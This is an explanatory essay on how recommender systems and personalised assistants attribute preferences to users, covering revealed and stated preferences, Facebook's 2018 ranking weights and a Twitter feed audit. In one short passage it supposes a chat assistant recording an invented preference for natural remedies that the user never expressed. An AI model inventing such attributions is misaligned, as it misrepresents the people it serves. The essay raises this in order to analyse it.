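# Telling users' own preferences from those that personalised AI attributes to them

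## What it means for a preference to be one's own or attributed

Personalised AI systems choose what to show or tell each person by estimating what that person wants. Social media feeds, advertising systems, film recommenders and chat assistants that keep notes on their users all work this way. The estimate is an attributed preference, which the system assigns to a person and acts on, whether or not the person has it. A person's own preference is one that they hold and would recognise as theirs, though philosophers disagree about what this requires. The two often match. When they differ, it can be hard to tell, because the people who run the system usually have only a record of the person's behaviour, and the attribution was based on that same record.

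Suppose a woman spends an evening watching videos about lymphoma because a friend is waiting for biopsy results. The app logs fourteen videos, most of which she finished. An analyst who saw only the log could not tell whether she has become interested in medicine, fears she is ill herself, or wants to help someone who may be ill, or whether she is frightened and cannot stop, and wishes the videos would go away. A system that assumed the first would offer her lectures on oncology, while one that assumed the last would offer her videos on other subjects.

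### How a system arrives at an attribution

Recommender systems are the programs that pick items for feeds and online shops. Most of them follow similar principles, despite their reputation as black boxes, according to *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), a survey that draws on the experience of practitioners at large platforms. In outline, the process has four steps, and designers make decisions at each one.

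1. The system collects signals. Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016), in *Behaviorism is Not Enough*, divide these into behavioural data, such as clicks and purchases, and expressed preferences, such as ratings and survey answers. Designers decide which to record. In the example they record seconds of viewing and have no field for the reason.
2. The signals feed a user model, the stored representation of a person from which the system predicts what they want. It may be a list of numbers or, in some chat assistants, a page of text. Designers decide what it can express. A model with a place for "interested in cancer" and none for "worried about a friend" can only file the evening under the interest.
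3. From the user model the system predicts how the person would respond to each item it might show. Designers decide which response to predict: a click, a finished video, a high rating.
4. The system ranks the items by an objective, the quantity that designers set it to maximise, and shows those at the top. In most recommenders the core of the objective is some form of engagement, meaning recorded interaction such as clicks, likes, comments and viewing time, although other signals count too.

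A standard technique, matrix factorisation, gives an idea of what an attributed preference looks like from the inside. In the version that Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, trained on film ratings, the predicted rating of film *m* by user *i* is

μ + bᵢ + bₘ + pᵢ · qₘ

Here μ is a baseline common to all ratings, bᵢ reflects how generously this user rates, and bₘ reflects how well people in general like the film. Only the last term, the product of pᵢ and qₘ, concerns the match between this person and this film. Both are lists of numbers, and their product is large when they have large values of the same sign in the same positions. The fitting procedure sets these numbers to whatever values best reproduce the ratings already in the data, without anyone entering a description such as "likes slow Westerns". The system's only representation of the person's taste is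 the list pᵢ.

The objective in step four usually rests on a proxy, a measurable signal that stands in for what the designers care about, such as watch time for enjoyment. *What are you optimizing for?* (2021) describes how designers name an outcome they care about, turn it into a metric, and use the metric to adjust what the system recommends. Ekstrand and Willemsen point out that every such metric, whether sales or click-through rate, reflects a value judgement about what makes a recommendation good.

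A system can therefore predict perfectly and still attribute wrongly. The forecast that the woman will watch a fifteenth video may well be correct, but it is a mistake to treat it as showing that she wants it. The usual defence of recommenders depends on that inference. *Like It or Not* (Khosrowi and Beck, 2026) describes the defence as the claim that recommenders estimate people's preferences and do them good by satisfying them. The paper rejects this claim. Even someone who accepts it needs the estimate to be of a preference, and a forecast of viewing time may not be.

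### Revealed, stated and endorsed preferences

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation of the form "someone prefers X to Y". There are several ways to find out whether someone has such a preference, and each has a sense of the word named after it.

A revealed preference is what an observer takes a person to want, based on what that person chose or did. The idea comes from economics. Economists had long explained choices by the pleasure people expected from them, but around 1900 Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further, proposing to "start anew" and define preference by choice, without reference to mental states. Under the simplest such rule, X is at least as good as Y for a person if she chooses X from a set that also contains Y. Most economists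 never fully adopted Samuelson's proposal, and he may have changed his mind about it. The method is still used to derive a ranking from observed choices and to check whether those choices are consistent.

Online platforms also infer what users want from what they do. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, call a version of this assumption "ubiquitous" in the way platforms build user models. Samuelson's shopper chooses from a shelf that the economist didn't stock, but in a feed, the system that infers the user's preferences also selects the options. A woman who picks a video from a screen full of lymphoma videos has shown at most that she prefers it to the others on the screen and to putting the phone down.

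In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected to inferring preference from choice, because people also choose from other motives. *Preference, Deliberation and Satisfaction* (2006) takes his lecture on the subject to show that satisfying the kind of preference that choice reveals need not leave the person better off. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example in the spirit of Sen's later work. Erna, a dinner guest, can have the last apple in the bowl or nothing, and out of politeness she takes nothing. Had there been an orange as well, she would have taken the apple. By the simple rule that choice reveals preference, her first choice shows that she likes no fruit at least as much as an apple, and her second suggests the reverse, yet her taste for apples is the same throughout. A defender of revealed preference can reply that "the last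 apple" and "an apple" are different options, which makes Erna consistent again. But to describe the options that way, the observer has to know about her politeness beforehand, and Samuelson hoped to do without that sort of knowledge.

Ekstrand and Willemsen argue that recommender designers should collect stated preferences, meaning what people say they want when asked, alongside data on their behaviour. Their central argument concerns people who say one thing and do another. Such a person may misunderstand their own desires, and then the system should follow their clicks rather than their words. But they may instead be unhappy with what they do and want to change, and then following their clicks entrenches the habit. Clicks alone cannot distinguish the two cases. Ekstrand and Willemsen borrow an example from a 2014 talk by Neil Hunt of Netflix, where the key metric, people watching films,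 could not separate viewers who got value from the service from viewers with an addiction. Luke Thorburn, Jonathan Stray and Pri Bengani came to a similar view in a 2022 article. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's summary, *What Does it Mean to Give Someone What They Want?* (2022), states that watching people's choices cannot tell us what they want or what is best for them.

Ekstrand and Willemsen quote the view of practitioners, based on experience at Netflix and elsewhere, that behavioural signals "almost always" beat explicit ones. But much of that success is in predicting what people will do next, so it cannot show whether their actions reflect what they want.

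A more telling test, by Chen and colleagues, found that people know things about their own taste that recommenders' data do not contain. Between March 2023 and May 2024, the film-rating site MovieLens asked members how they expected to rate films they said they had not seen. For 551 of these guesses, from 277 members, the member rated the film at least a day later. The guesses had a correlation of 0.69 with the later ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's own predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for recommenders that Chen and colleagues trained on up to 33 million ratings. Adding members' guesses to all the information available to the recommenders reduced the squared error of the forecast by 26%.

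The members' advantage had limits. On old, heavily rated films, the machines did as well as the members or better. The trained recommenders also ranked a member's films about as well as the member did, with no statistically significant difference. Members ignored 98.8% of the prompts, so the evidence comes from enthusiasts who chose to answer. Accuracy was judged against a second rating by the same member, which leaves open how either statement relates to what the member would choose to watch.

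Stated interests fit behaviour less closely when the question is broad. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of personalised news recommendation, compared the interests that 698 readers had listed with what they clicked. A reader's most-clicked category was on their list 77% of the time, compared with 55 to 62% for lists generated by chance. But on average, only 23% of the categories that appeared in either a reader's list or their most-read categories appeared in both. Some of that gap must come from short lists and passing events. Some may also come from reading that people would rather not do, but the figures don't show how much.

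That possibility is why we need a further term, the endorsed preference, which is what a person would stand by after reflection. In the philosopher Richard Arneson's version, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, it is what someone would prefer after thorough, calm deliberation with full information and no errors of reasoning. As the Encyclopedia observes, there is no easy way to work out what that would be for any actual person. *Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that behavioural data cannot supply it, and gives the example of a reader who clicks on headlines about forgotten celebrities but wishes they weren't drawn to them. That claim is a little too strong, because someone who sets a time limit on an app, or deletes it, has done something observable that bears on which of their habits they endorse. But people do such things far less often than they click.

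Psychologists often describe this kind of conflict in terms of two modes of thought. System 1 is fast, automatic and intuitive, and System 2 is slow, effortful and reflective.

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, use the distinction to explain why the 20 young Americans they interviewed often engaged with low-quality posts while saying they wanted reliable ones. They had screened out the four people who showed no such gap, so the study can describe how the gap feels but not how common it is. Kleinberg and colleagues use the same labels for an impulsive self and a forward-looking one, and count the forward-looking self's preferences as the person's actual ones. This modelling decision suits the woman with the lymphoma videos better than it suits someone who sincerely believes they ought to like opera.

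### Preferences that form in the asking

Watching and asking share an assumption, namely that the preference already exists and only needs recording. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), reviews a line of psychological experiments that tell against it. One took place on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, where players considered pairs of bets like this one:

- an 11/12 chance to win 12 chips and a 1/12 chance to lose 24;
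- a 2/12 chance to win 79 chips and a 10/12 chance to lose 5.

Both bets pay 9 chips on average. Players first chose between them and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each. They chose each bet about equally often. But 87% of those who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the risky one.

People's choices rank the bets in the opposite order from their prices. Slovic argues that naming a price in money draws attention to the money a bet could win, while choosing draws attention to the odds. Consistent with this, reversals fell from 41% to 24% in an experiment that replaced cash prizes with things like dinners and cinema passes. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the effect and controlled for thirteen possible flaws, but the reversals persisted. Slovic concludes that when options are important, complex or unfamiliar, people construct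 their preferences on the spot rather than reading them off a "master list", and the form of the question affects the result.

Telling a designer to "read off the true preference" is therefore doubtful advice. A click and a star rating are two ways of measuring a preference, and when they disagree, there may be no further fact that shows which was accurate. This argument has limits, because later experimenters eliminated preference reversals in markets with repeated trials, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, so experience seems able to settle a preference. A person can also have no fixed ranking of cookery videos against travel videos and still be quite certain that she has seen enough about lymphoma.

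The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes gaps in a person's preferences that can be filled in only one way from gaps that can be filled in several. If reflection would lead the person to a single answer, a system can be right or wrong about that answer before they have reflected. If reflection could lead to several, whatever the system shows first may determine which one they reach.

### Misreading, invention and influence

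An attribution can fail in three ways, and each calls for different evidence. One is misreading, a wrong inference from real signals. Kleinberg and colleagues compare it to a host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping the host will move the bowl. The host means well and has observed correctly, but watching the guest eat more chips won't show which is true, since the guest will probably eat the second bowl either way. The host could ask, though the cautions above about how far to trust answers still apply.

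A system invents a preference when it attributes one to a user without any evidence. Suppose a woman asks a chat assistant how doctors treat lymphoma, and the assistant stores a note that she prefers natural remedies, though nothing she said or did suggests this. An invented preference can be identified by looking for the signal it came from and finding none, which is feasible when the user model is text and much harder when it is a list of numbers. A guess based on what similar users like is a less clear case, because there is evidence for it, but that evidence is about other people.

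Influence occurs when the person changes to fit the attribution. Chen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people shifted their ratings towards a displayed prediction, and a field experiment on MovieLens in which recommendations changed what members expected of films and, through that, what they watched. If the app keeps showing the woman illness videos for months after her friend's results come back clear, she may come to seek them out. The profile would then describe her correctly, and she would confirm it if asked. To detect the influence, an investigator would need to know what she wanted before the videos started, or what similar people who never received them want.

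## How Facebook's ranking weights defined what users want

A feed that ranks posts by predicted behaviour has to compare different kinds of behaviour. If a user will probably like one post and might comment on another, predictions alone don't determine which post should go first. Someone has to decide how many likes a comment is worth. Employees at Facebook, whose parent company is now called Meta, made that decision in little more than a month at the end of 2017. The weights they chose became public in 2021, after Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed internal documents to the Securities and Exchange Commission and Congress.

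### Scoring a post

Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, summarise a workshop at which staff from seven platforms compared notes with academics. The core of a ranking algorithm, they report, is typically a weighted sum of engagement predictions:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is a model's estimate of the probability that this user will take a particular action on this post, such as liking, commenting or resharing. Each w is a ranking weight, the number of points that designers assign to that action. The system multiplies each probability by its weight, adds up the results for each post and ranks posts from the highest total to the lowest. Working systems are more complicated, often with hundreds of further terms.

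Suppose a user could see either of two posts, and the only actions that count are likes and comments.

| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Chance of a comment | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Score if a like earns 1 and a comment earns 1 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Score if a like earns 1 and a comment earns 15 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

A leads easily with equal weights, but B leads when a comment earns fifteen points. The order flips once a comment is worth more than 7.5 likes, even though the user and the system's predictions about them stay the same.

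Engineers can check the model's probabilities against what users do. If it gives each of a thousand posts a 20% chance of a like, about 200 likes should follow. They cannot check the weights this way, because counting likes and comments does not show whether a comment is worth fifteen likes to the person who writes it. A weight is an assumption about what an action means, and it may suit one user but not another. A high weight on comments may be about right for someone who comments to congratulate friends. If another user comments mainly to object, the same weight fills her feed with posts she objects to, and a more accurate model makes her feed worse because it better predicts which posts she will comment on.

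Meta describes its rankings in terms of what users want, though a platform could argue that its score only ranks posts by what the company values. In *Facebook Feed Ranked Comments AI system*, Meta states that it aims to show people content they enjoy and find interesting, and that it does this by selecting what they are most likely to engage with.

### Points for a meaningful interaction

In January 2018, Facebook changed the goal of its News Feed from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. Mosseri (2018) announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the system would predict which posts people might want to interact with their friends about, and show them higher. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited research that passively watching videos was worse for well-being than interacting with people, and said he expected time spent on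 Facebook to fall.

The company also wanted its new metric, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), to reverse a decline in comments, likes and reshares, though it publicised this motive less. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported from the documents that all three had declined through 2017 and that staff feared users might eventually leave.

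Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, describes an internal note from December 2017 on how staff chose the weights. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also analysed experiments in which some posts got a few more likes and others a few more comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would go on to write. For the first half of 2018 they settled on these values:

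| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation (RSVP) | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant, roughly, if it had at least five different words. Hagey and Horwitz give the same points for likes, reactions and significant comments, but 30 for an RSVP. A multiplier then adjusted the total for how close the two people were. It was 0.5 if they only belonged to the same group and 0.3 if they were strangers, so a significant comment between strangers still earned nine points.

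The two articles also differ on what the points were for. Hagey and Horwitz describe them as a measure of the feed's success, while Metz describes them as part of the ranking. A point system can do both. Staff can add up the points for past interactions to judge whether the feed is improving, while the ranking formula applies similar points to the interactions it predicts.

As Metz describes them, the survey concerned feedback, the experiments concerned what makes people post again, and neither involved asking readers which posts they wanted to see. So a comment earned thirty points partly because of its effect on the person who received it. A post could rise in a woman's feed because a comment from her would encourage her cousin to keep posting. She may well want to encourage her cousin, but the formula's designers had not asked, and the formula would count her comment the same way if she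 didn't.

### The angry reaction

In 2016, Facebook added five emoji reactions to the like button: "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry". From 2017, its ranking counted each reaction as five likes, according to Merrill and Oremus (2021) in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*. Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji takes an extra step, so the post must have made a stronger impression. One employee warned that the change might favour controversial posts and let in more spam, abuse and clickbait.

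The angry reaction is an unusually clear example of a signal that users and designers can interpret in opposite ways. A user may be angry at the event in a news story and glad to have heard about it, or angry at whoever posted the story. Zuckerberg once told a user publicly that the angry reaction could express dislike. Anyone who used it that way added five points to a post they disliked, and the system would show them similar posts more often. In a 2019 note that Metz cites, staff warned that people in Myanmar took the "Haha" reaction as an insult on posts that weren't jokes.

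Facebook cut the weight of all emoji reactions from five points to four in 2018, and to one and a half in 2020. In September 2020 it decided to set "angry" to zero, and it raised "love" to two. In 2019, staff had proposed weighting the reactions differently from one another, but the proposal failed at the last minute. An employee later explained that Facebook had been cautious because separate weights would have meant distinguishing between emotions. But giving the reactions equal weights was also a judgement about emotions, because it made an angry face count as much as a heart.

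A proposal from July 2020 records that staff had talked to "Comms" about whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 for angry reactions would be easier to defend to outsiders. By then the company had evidence relevant to choosing the weight. Its data scientists had found in 2019 that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic political posts and low-quality news, and other research had found that users consistently disliked getting them on their own posts.

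After Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, company data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity did not change. This is fairly good evidence that angry reactions had not been identifying posts people wanted, since we would otherwise expect some loss of activity when the system stopped counting them. However, Facebook adjusted other weights in the same round of changes and stopped counting one-character comments, which had each been worth fifteen likes.

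Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticised Merrill and Oremus for singling out anger in their headline and opening, when all five emoji had the same weight. Totals for the whole feed support the criticism. In a 2020 document, staff counted 429 million angry reactions a week, against 11 billion "love" reactions and 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, the angry reactions would have come to about 2.1 billion points, roughly a thirtieth of what likes contributed. They could lift particular posts a long way, but comments probably did more to favour angry material, since people also comment when they are angry and a long comment counted for six times as much as an emoji.

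### What happened to the feed

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about the success of a BuzzFeed list of things that white people are "guilty of saying". The list had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it or arguing with each other about race. Peretti wrote that the new ranking did not reward meaningful interactions and that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. He had a commercial interest in the matter, but Metz describes a memo from that November in which a Facebook researcher reported that BuzzFeed posts with more negative comments got more clicks, and that the same was true across 13 other popular publishers and sites.

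Other staff memos were blunter. A team of data scientists wrote of "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news, and researchers found misinformation and violent content "inordinately prevalent" among reshares. Political parties also adapted. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to increase its share of negative posts from half to 80%. A Polish voter who clicked on an attack in 2019 was choosing from posts that the weights had helped to produce, so her click was weaker evidence of a taste for attacks than it would have been a few years earlier.

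Facebook disputed much of the criticism. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and that the company had a team working to limit this. A spokeswoman told Metz that the company had tested several versions before launch and that the change was not radical, since the ranking already used likes, comments and shares. In a memo to staff, *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, the company defended the change as the product of internal and external research on well-being and argued that one platform's ranking could not explain polarisation across a whole society.

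That last argument is reasonable, but it does not show that the new feed gave users more of what they wanted. Facebook had some evidence on this from a holdout group of users who did not get the new ranking. Cunningham and colleagues collected the results from leaked documents. In a survey of 100,000 people in 2018, Facebook found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and those who had gone six months without it. The number reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%. Differences in whether people found their feed relevant, or felt it showed them the people who mattered to them, were barely significant or not significant.

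These results count against the strong claims on both sides. The change did not visibly make users happier, which was its announced purpose, nor did it make them measurably less happy than the holdout group. But if publishers and parties respond to the weights by posting angrier material, people in the holdout group can see it too, so the difference between the groups will understate the harm. In the summer of 2018, Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. A decline that affected everyone could explain this, but so could a year of bad news about Facebook.

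### From stars to clicks to watch time

Comments were one in a series of proxies for what users want. Early recommenders relied heavily on star ratings, which record opinions but come only from people who bother to give them. Netflix later replaced its five-star display with a "percentage match". According to *Simple Surveys* (2019), the change was meant to make clear that the figure was a personal prediction and not an average. Clicks are far more plentiful than star ratings, but a misleading title can easily attract them because people click before they see the content.

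In 2012 YouTube stopped maximising clicks alone and began to maximise a combination of clicks and watch time. Cunningham and colleagues cite YouTube's report that clicks fell at first but retention, meaning people's continued use of the service, rose in the long run. As at Facebook, a new formula changed which videos counted as wanted, though no change in the viewers had prompted it.

The two companies defined what users want differently. Six years after YouTube gave more weight to time, Mosseri told CNN that Facebook was slightly overvaluing time and undervaluing meaningful interactions. Either company could have been right about its own service, since people may use YouTube to watch things and Facebook to keep up with friends. But for someone who used both, YouTube defined her wants by the time she spent, while Facebook increasingly defined them by comments.

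### Business goals and the argument from return visits

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a platform can set objectives. The highest level is company-wide goals, such as revenue and the number of daily users. Below that, teams have goals for six to twelve months, which they measure against a holdout group. Staff then use trials of one or two weeks to decide whether to launch a feature. The lowest level is the ranking formula, with its weights on predicted clicks and comments. Business goals usually reach a user's feed indirectly. Staff keep the weights that do well in trials, and the trials track the higher-level goals, so nobody has to enter revenue in the formula.

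Facebook's filings warned investors that revenue might suffer if users became less engaged, as Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin point out in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*. A decision from 2020 shows the pressure to keep users engaged. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on divisive content, proposed reducing harmful content by removing a boost for posts that long chains of users were likely to reshare. By her account, Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the change if it lowered MSI by much. Facebook had introduced that metric two years earlier in the name of well-being.

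The companies reply that the two kinds of goal agree in the long run, because people return to what serves them. "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them," an employee said in an internal training video about the 2018 change. Zuckerberg made the same argument in public, predicting that people would spend less time on Facebook but that both the community and the business would benefit.

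Facebook once removed some of the terms that penalise low-quality posts from the rankings of a random group of users. After a month they were more active than other users by most measures, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and passed that of the comparison group. In both cases, people shown more of the low-quality content they had been clicking on eventually used the platform less than people shown less of it, so a platform will treat its users better if it judges ranking changes by their effects over two years rather than two weeks.

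But returning is also behaviour that needs interpreting. People come back because their friends are there, because a club posts its meeting times there, or because they can't stop. Measuring return visits doesn't make it easier to solve Netflix's problem of telling satisfied viewers from addicted ones. Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they didn't like them. Retention also measures someone's use of the whole service, so it is little help in identifying which of the hundreds of posts they saw were the ones they came for.

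Even a designer who accepts retention as the goal will struggle to derive the weights from it. Cunningham and colleagues explain that this would take many large, long experiments, which could still test only a small fraction of the possible combinations. Estimates from ordinary usage data are more precise, but they are biased by unrecorded differences between users. Participants in the workshop reached no consensus on the best method. Designers therefore rely heavily on judgement when they set weights, as Facebook's did in December 2017.

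### Asking about "true interest"

Platforms can instead survey users about individual posts, as five of the seven platforms at the 2024 workshop already did. Only a small fraction of users ever see a survey, so platforms train a model to predict what everyone else would have answered. These predictions can be weak, and one platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 with real answers. The practice has continued to spread, and Gai (2026) describes a short-video recommender that keeps adjusting as new questionnaire answers come in.

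Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes one such system in detail. Reels is Facebook's feed of short videos. Meta's engineers acknowledge that likes, shares and watch time are noisy and can miss what people care about. Each day Meta picks some viewing sessions at random and asks the viewers, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", with answers from 1 to 5. The engineers weighted the answers to correct for who was asked and who replied. They then compared the answers with what their earlier rules and a new model trained on the surveys inferred about users' interests.

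| | Earlier rules | Survey-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Of the videos it called a match, share that viewers called a match (precision) | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Of the videos that viewers called a match, share it found (recall) | 45.4% | 66.1% |
| Share of all its judgements that were correct (accuracy) | 59.5% | 71.5% |

Together, the three percentages imply that viewers called about 39% of the videos a match. Always guessing "no match" would therefore have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the earlier rules. The new model is clearly better, but viewers disagreed with more than a third of the matches it predicted. In trials with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

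Meta calls the result a model of "true interest", but designers still make most of the decisions they made in 2018. They choose the question, and workshop participants had often found that "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" get different answers. A question about interests is also ambiguous. The woman with the lymphoma videos could honestly answer 5, because nothing interests her more that evening, or 1, because she has no interest in medicine. Designers also reduce the five-point scale to yes or no. The predicted answer goes into what Meta calls the "final value formula" alongside the other predictions, where a high score earns a video a "modest boost" whose size the engineers choose.

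Most users never see the survey, so the model estimates their answers, largely from the main system's predictions of what they will do, such as whether they will like or share the video. The formula therefore uses a guess, based on behaviour, about what these users would have said. That guess may be better than one based on watch time alone, but it is still a preference the system attributes to them.

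*Retentive Relevance*, a study by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, shows how a business goal can determine which question to ask users. The researchers put three questions to separate samples of between 58,000 and 77,000 users of a large video feed. The questions were the one about interests, whether the video had been worth the user's time, and how likely the user was to return to the platform for more posts like it. The researchers then used past behaviour and other data to predict who would come back the next day, and were right 78% of the time. Adding the answer about returning raised this to 83%, while adding either of the other answers made no significant difference.

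Bakhshi and colleagues built the question about returning into the ranking. A video gets a fixed boost if the model predicts a more than 76% chance that the user would answer "likely to return", a penalty if the chance is below 38%, and no adjustment in between. Over 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.03% and "not interested" feedback fell by 2.6%. The drop in that feedback suggests that users got fewer videos they didn't want, though they acknowledge that two weeks is too short to establish a lasting benefit to users.

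Answers to the question about returning had a correlation of only 0.58 with answers about interests and 0.63 with answers about whether a video was worth the time, so the three questions would not always favour the same videos. When the answers differ, users have said different things about what they want. The researchers chose among the questions by checking which one best predicted another visit, which makes sense for a company that wants people to come back.

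## What Twitter users said about the posts chosen for them

Platforms choose the questions when they survey their own users, and Meta chose the one that best predicted another visit. Outside researchers can ask something else if they can find out what the feed would have shown each person. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) did this for Twitter (now X) over two weeks in February 2023. They registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, which left them little room to pick out striking results afterwards.

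### Two timelines for each person

The researchers recruited 806 people through a website that pays people for online tasks. All of them lived in the United States, used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Each installed a browser extension that opened their Twitter home page and copied the first ten posts Twitter's ranking had chosen for them, while an overlay hid the posts. At the same time, the researchers retrieved the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed. They left out advertisements.

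Participants then answered questions about all of these posts, mixed together in random order. They rated how angry, sad, anxious or happy the author seemed, and how the post made them feel. If a post was political, they said how far left or right it leaned, whether it was hostile to the other side, and whether it made them feel better or worse about people on the left and the right. They also said whether they wanted "to be shown tweets like" it when they used Twitter, answering yes, indifferent or no. A session took about half an hour and paid $10. The study has 1,730 completed sessions, and some people took part more than once.

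Earlier studies had found that angry posts attract more engagement, but that might only mean that people follow angry accounts. Comparing each person's ranked posts with the newest posts from accounts they follow largely rules out this explanation, but it does not show that the ranking exploits impulses. Someone who follows a columnist may, on reflection, prefer her furious posts to her holiday photos, and Twitter has no setting for that. A ranking that moved the furious posts up would match that considered preference, and an outside observer could not distinguish it from one that exploited an impulse.

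The question about each post was meant to separate users' own preferences from those the ranking attributes to them. If people deliberately prefer the posts the ranking adds, they should say they want them.

### What the ranking added

The study reports most effects in standard deviations (SD) of participants' averages for the newest posts. The posts that Twitter's ranking chose expressed more anger (0.47 SD), sadness (0.22 SD) and anxiety (0.23 SD). They were also more partisan and showed more out-group animosity, or hostility towards the other political side (both 0.24 SD). They left readers angrier (0.27 SD), slightly happier (0.12 SD) and with a worse opinion of their political opponents (0.17 SD). Milli and colleagues had expected readers to feel happier and less angry, because they thought a company that tests for return visits would favour pleasant posts.

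These effects look smaller in the original units. Average anger rose from 0.35 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 4, and the share of posts with out-group animosity rose from 8.5% to 11.6%. Most posts in both lists were neither angry nor political.

People wanted the ranked posts slightly more than the newest ones overall (0.06 SD), but they wanted the ranked political posts less (−0.18 SD). The answers were distributed as follows:

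| "Do you want to be shown tweets like this?" | All posts, newest | All posts, ranked | Political posts, newest | Political posts, ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 62.6% | 64.8% | 59.8% | 55.7% |
| Indifferent | 24.0% | 21.9% | 24.0% | 22.4% |
| No | 13.4% | 13.3% | 16.2% | 22.0% |

Twitter's own randomised experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked timeline than with the chronological one. Time spent therefore suggests that users clearly prefer the ranking, but by their own account it barely improves their timeline and makes the political part worse. The political effect is modest. Readers still wanted more than half of the political posts that the ranking chose, and only about six more in every hundred were unwanted than in the chronological timeline.

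Some of those six may have little to do with engagement. Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter a few months earlier, appeared 1,387 times among the ranked posts, or about one in twelve, and 151 times among the newest. The newsletter Platformer reported at the time that Twitter had written code to boost his posts, which Musk denied. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same data by account in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*. They found that right-leaning accounts gained the most visibility from the ranking, whatever the reader's politics. The advantage disappeared once they controlled for attention from Musk, verification status and how agitating an account's posts were.

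If Twitter did promote its owner, some unwanted posts appeared because of a decision inside the company, and those posts aren't evidence of how well clicks measure what people want. The audit shows that the feed contained political posts people said they didn't want, but it is weaker evidence that optimising for engagement put them there.

### A timeline ranked by stated preference

In an analysis they had not registered in advance, Milli and colleagues built a third timeline from each person's answers. They scored each of the roughly twenty posts the person had rated (1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no) and kept the ten with the highest scores. They broke ties at random or, in a variant, in favour of posts without out-group animosity. The table compares the three timelines with the newest posts, in standard deviations.

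| | Twitter's ranking | Stated preference, random ties | Stated preference, ties against animosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed | 0.47 | 0.11 | −0.06 |
| Partisanship | 0.24 | 0.04 | −0.17 |
| Out-group animosity | 0.24 | 0.05 | −0.25 |
| Readers' happiness | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Wish to see such posts | 0.06 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The last row is bound to be high because the researchers selected posts by that answer. The anger figures are more informative. About half of the pool came from Twitter's ranking, so ten posts drawn from it at random would have scored somewhere near 0.24 for anger. The timeline built from people's answers scored 0.11. This counts against the idea that people, like the columnist's follower, deliberately want all the anger the ranking gives them.

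The stated-preference timeline was less partisan almost entirely because it dropped posts from the reader's political opponents. It was less hostile because it dropped attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on opponents were about as common as before. A platform that ranked posts by stated preferences might therefore show people more of what they already agree with. Milli and colleagues caution that their pool of posts was small and that Twitter's ranking had chosen half of it, so it may have contained few civil posts from opponents for people to choose.

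People said they wanted to see well over half of the posts, so there were often more wanted posts than places in the timeline, and a tie-breaking rule decided which to show. In the variant, this rule favoured posts without animosity. The share of hostile posts fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, and people's wish to see what was in the timeline did not fall. A designer who faithfully followed people's answers could therefore have built either timeline.

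### From saying no to not wanting

Some participants may have said they didn't want angry posts because saying they did would have looked bad. Psychologists call this social desirability bias, and online surveys reduce it without removing it. The answers give some reason to doubt that it explains the result. Participants who wanted to seem high-minded should have rejected attacks on their opponents as well as attacks on their own side, and they didn't. They may have seen nothing shameful in attacking opponents, but then shame wasn't distorting those answers.

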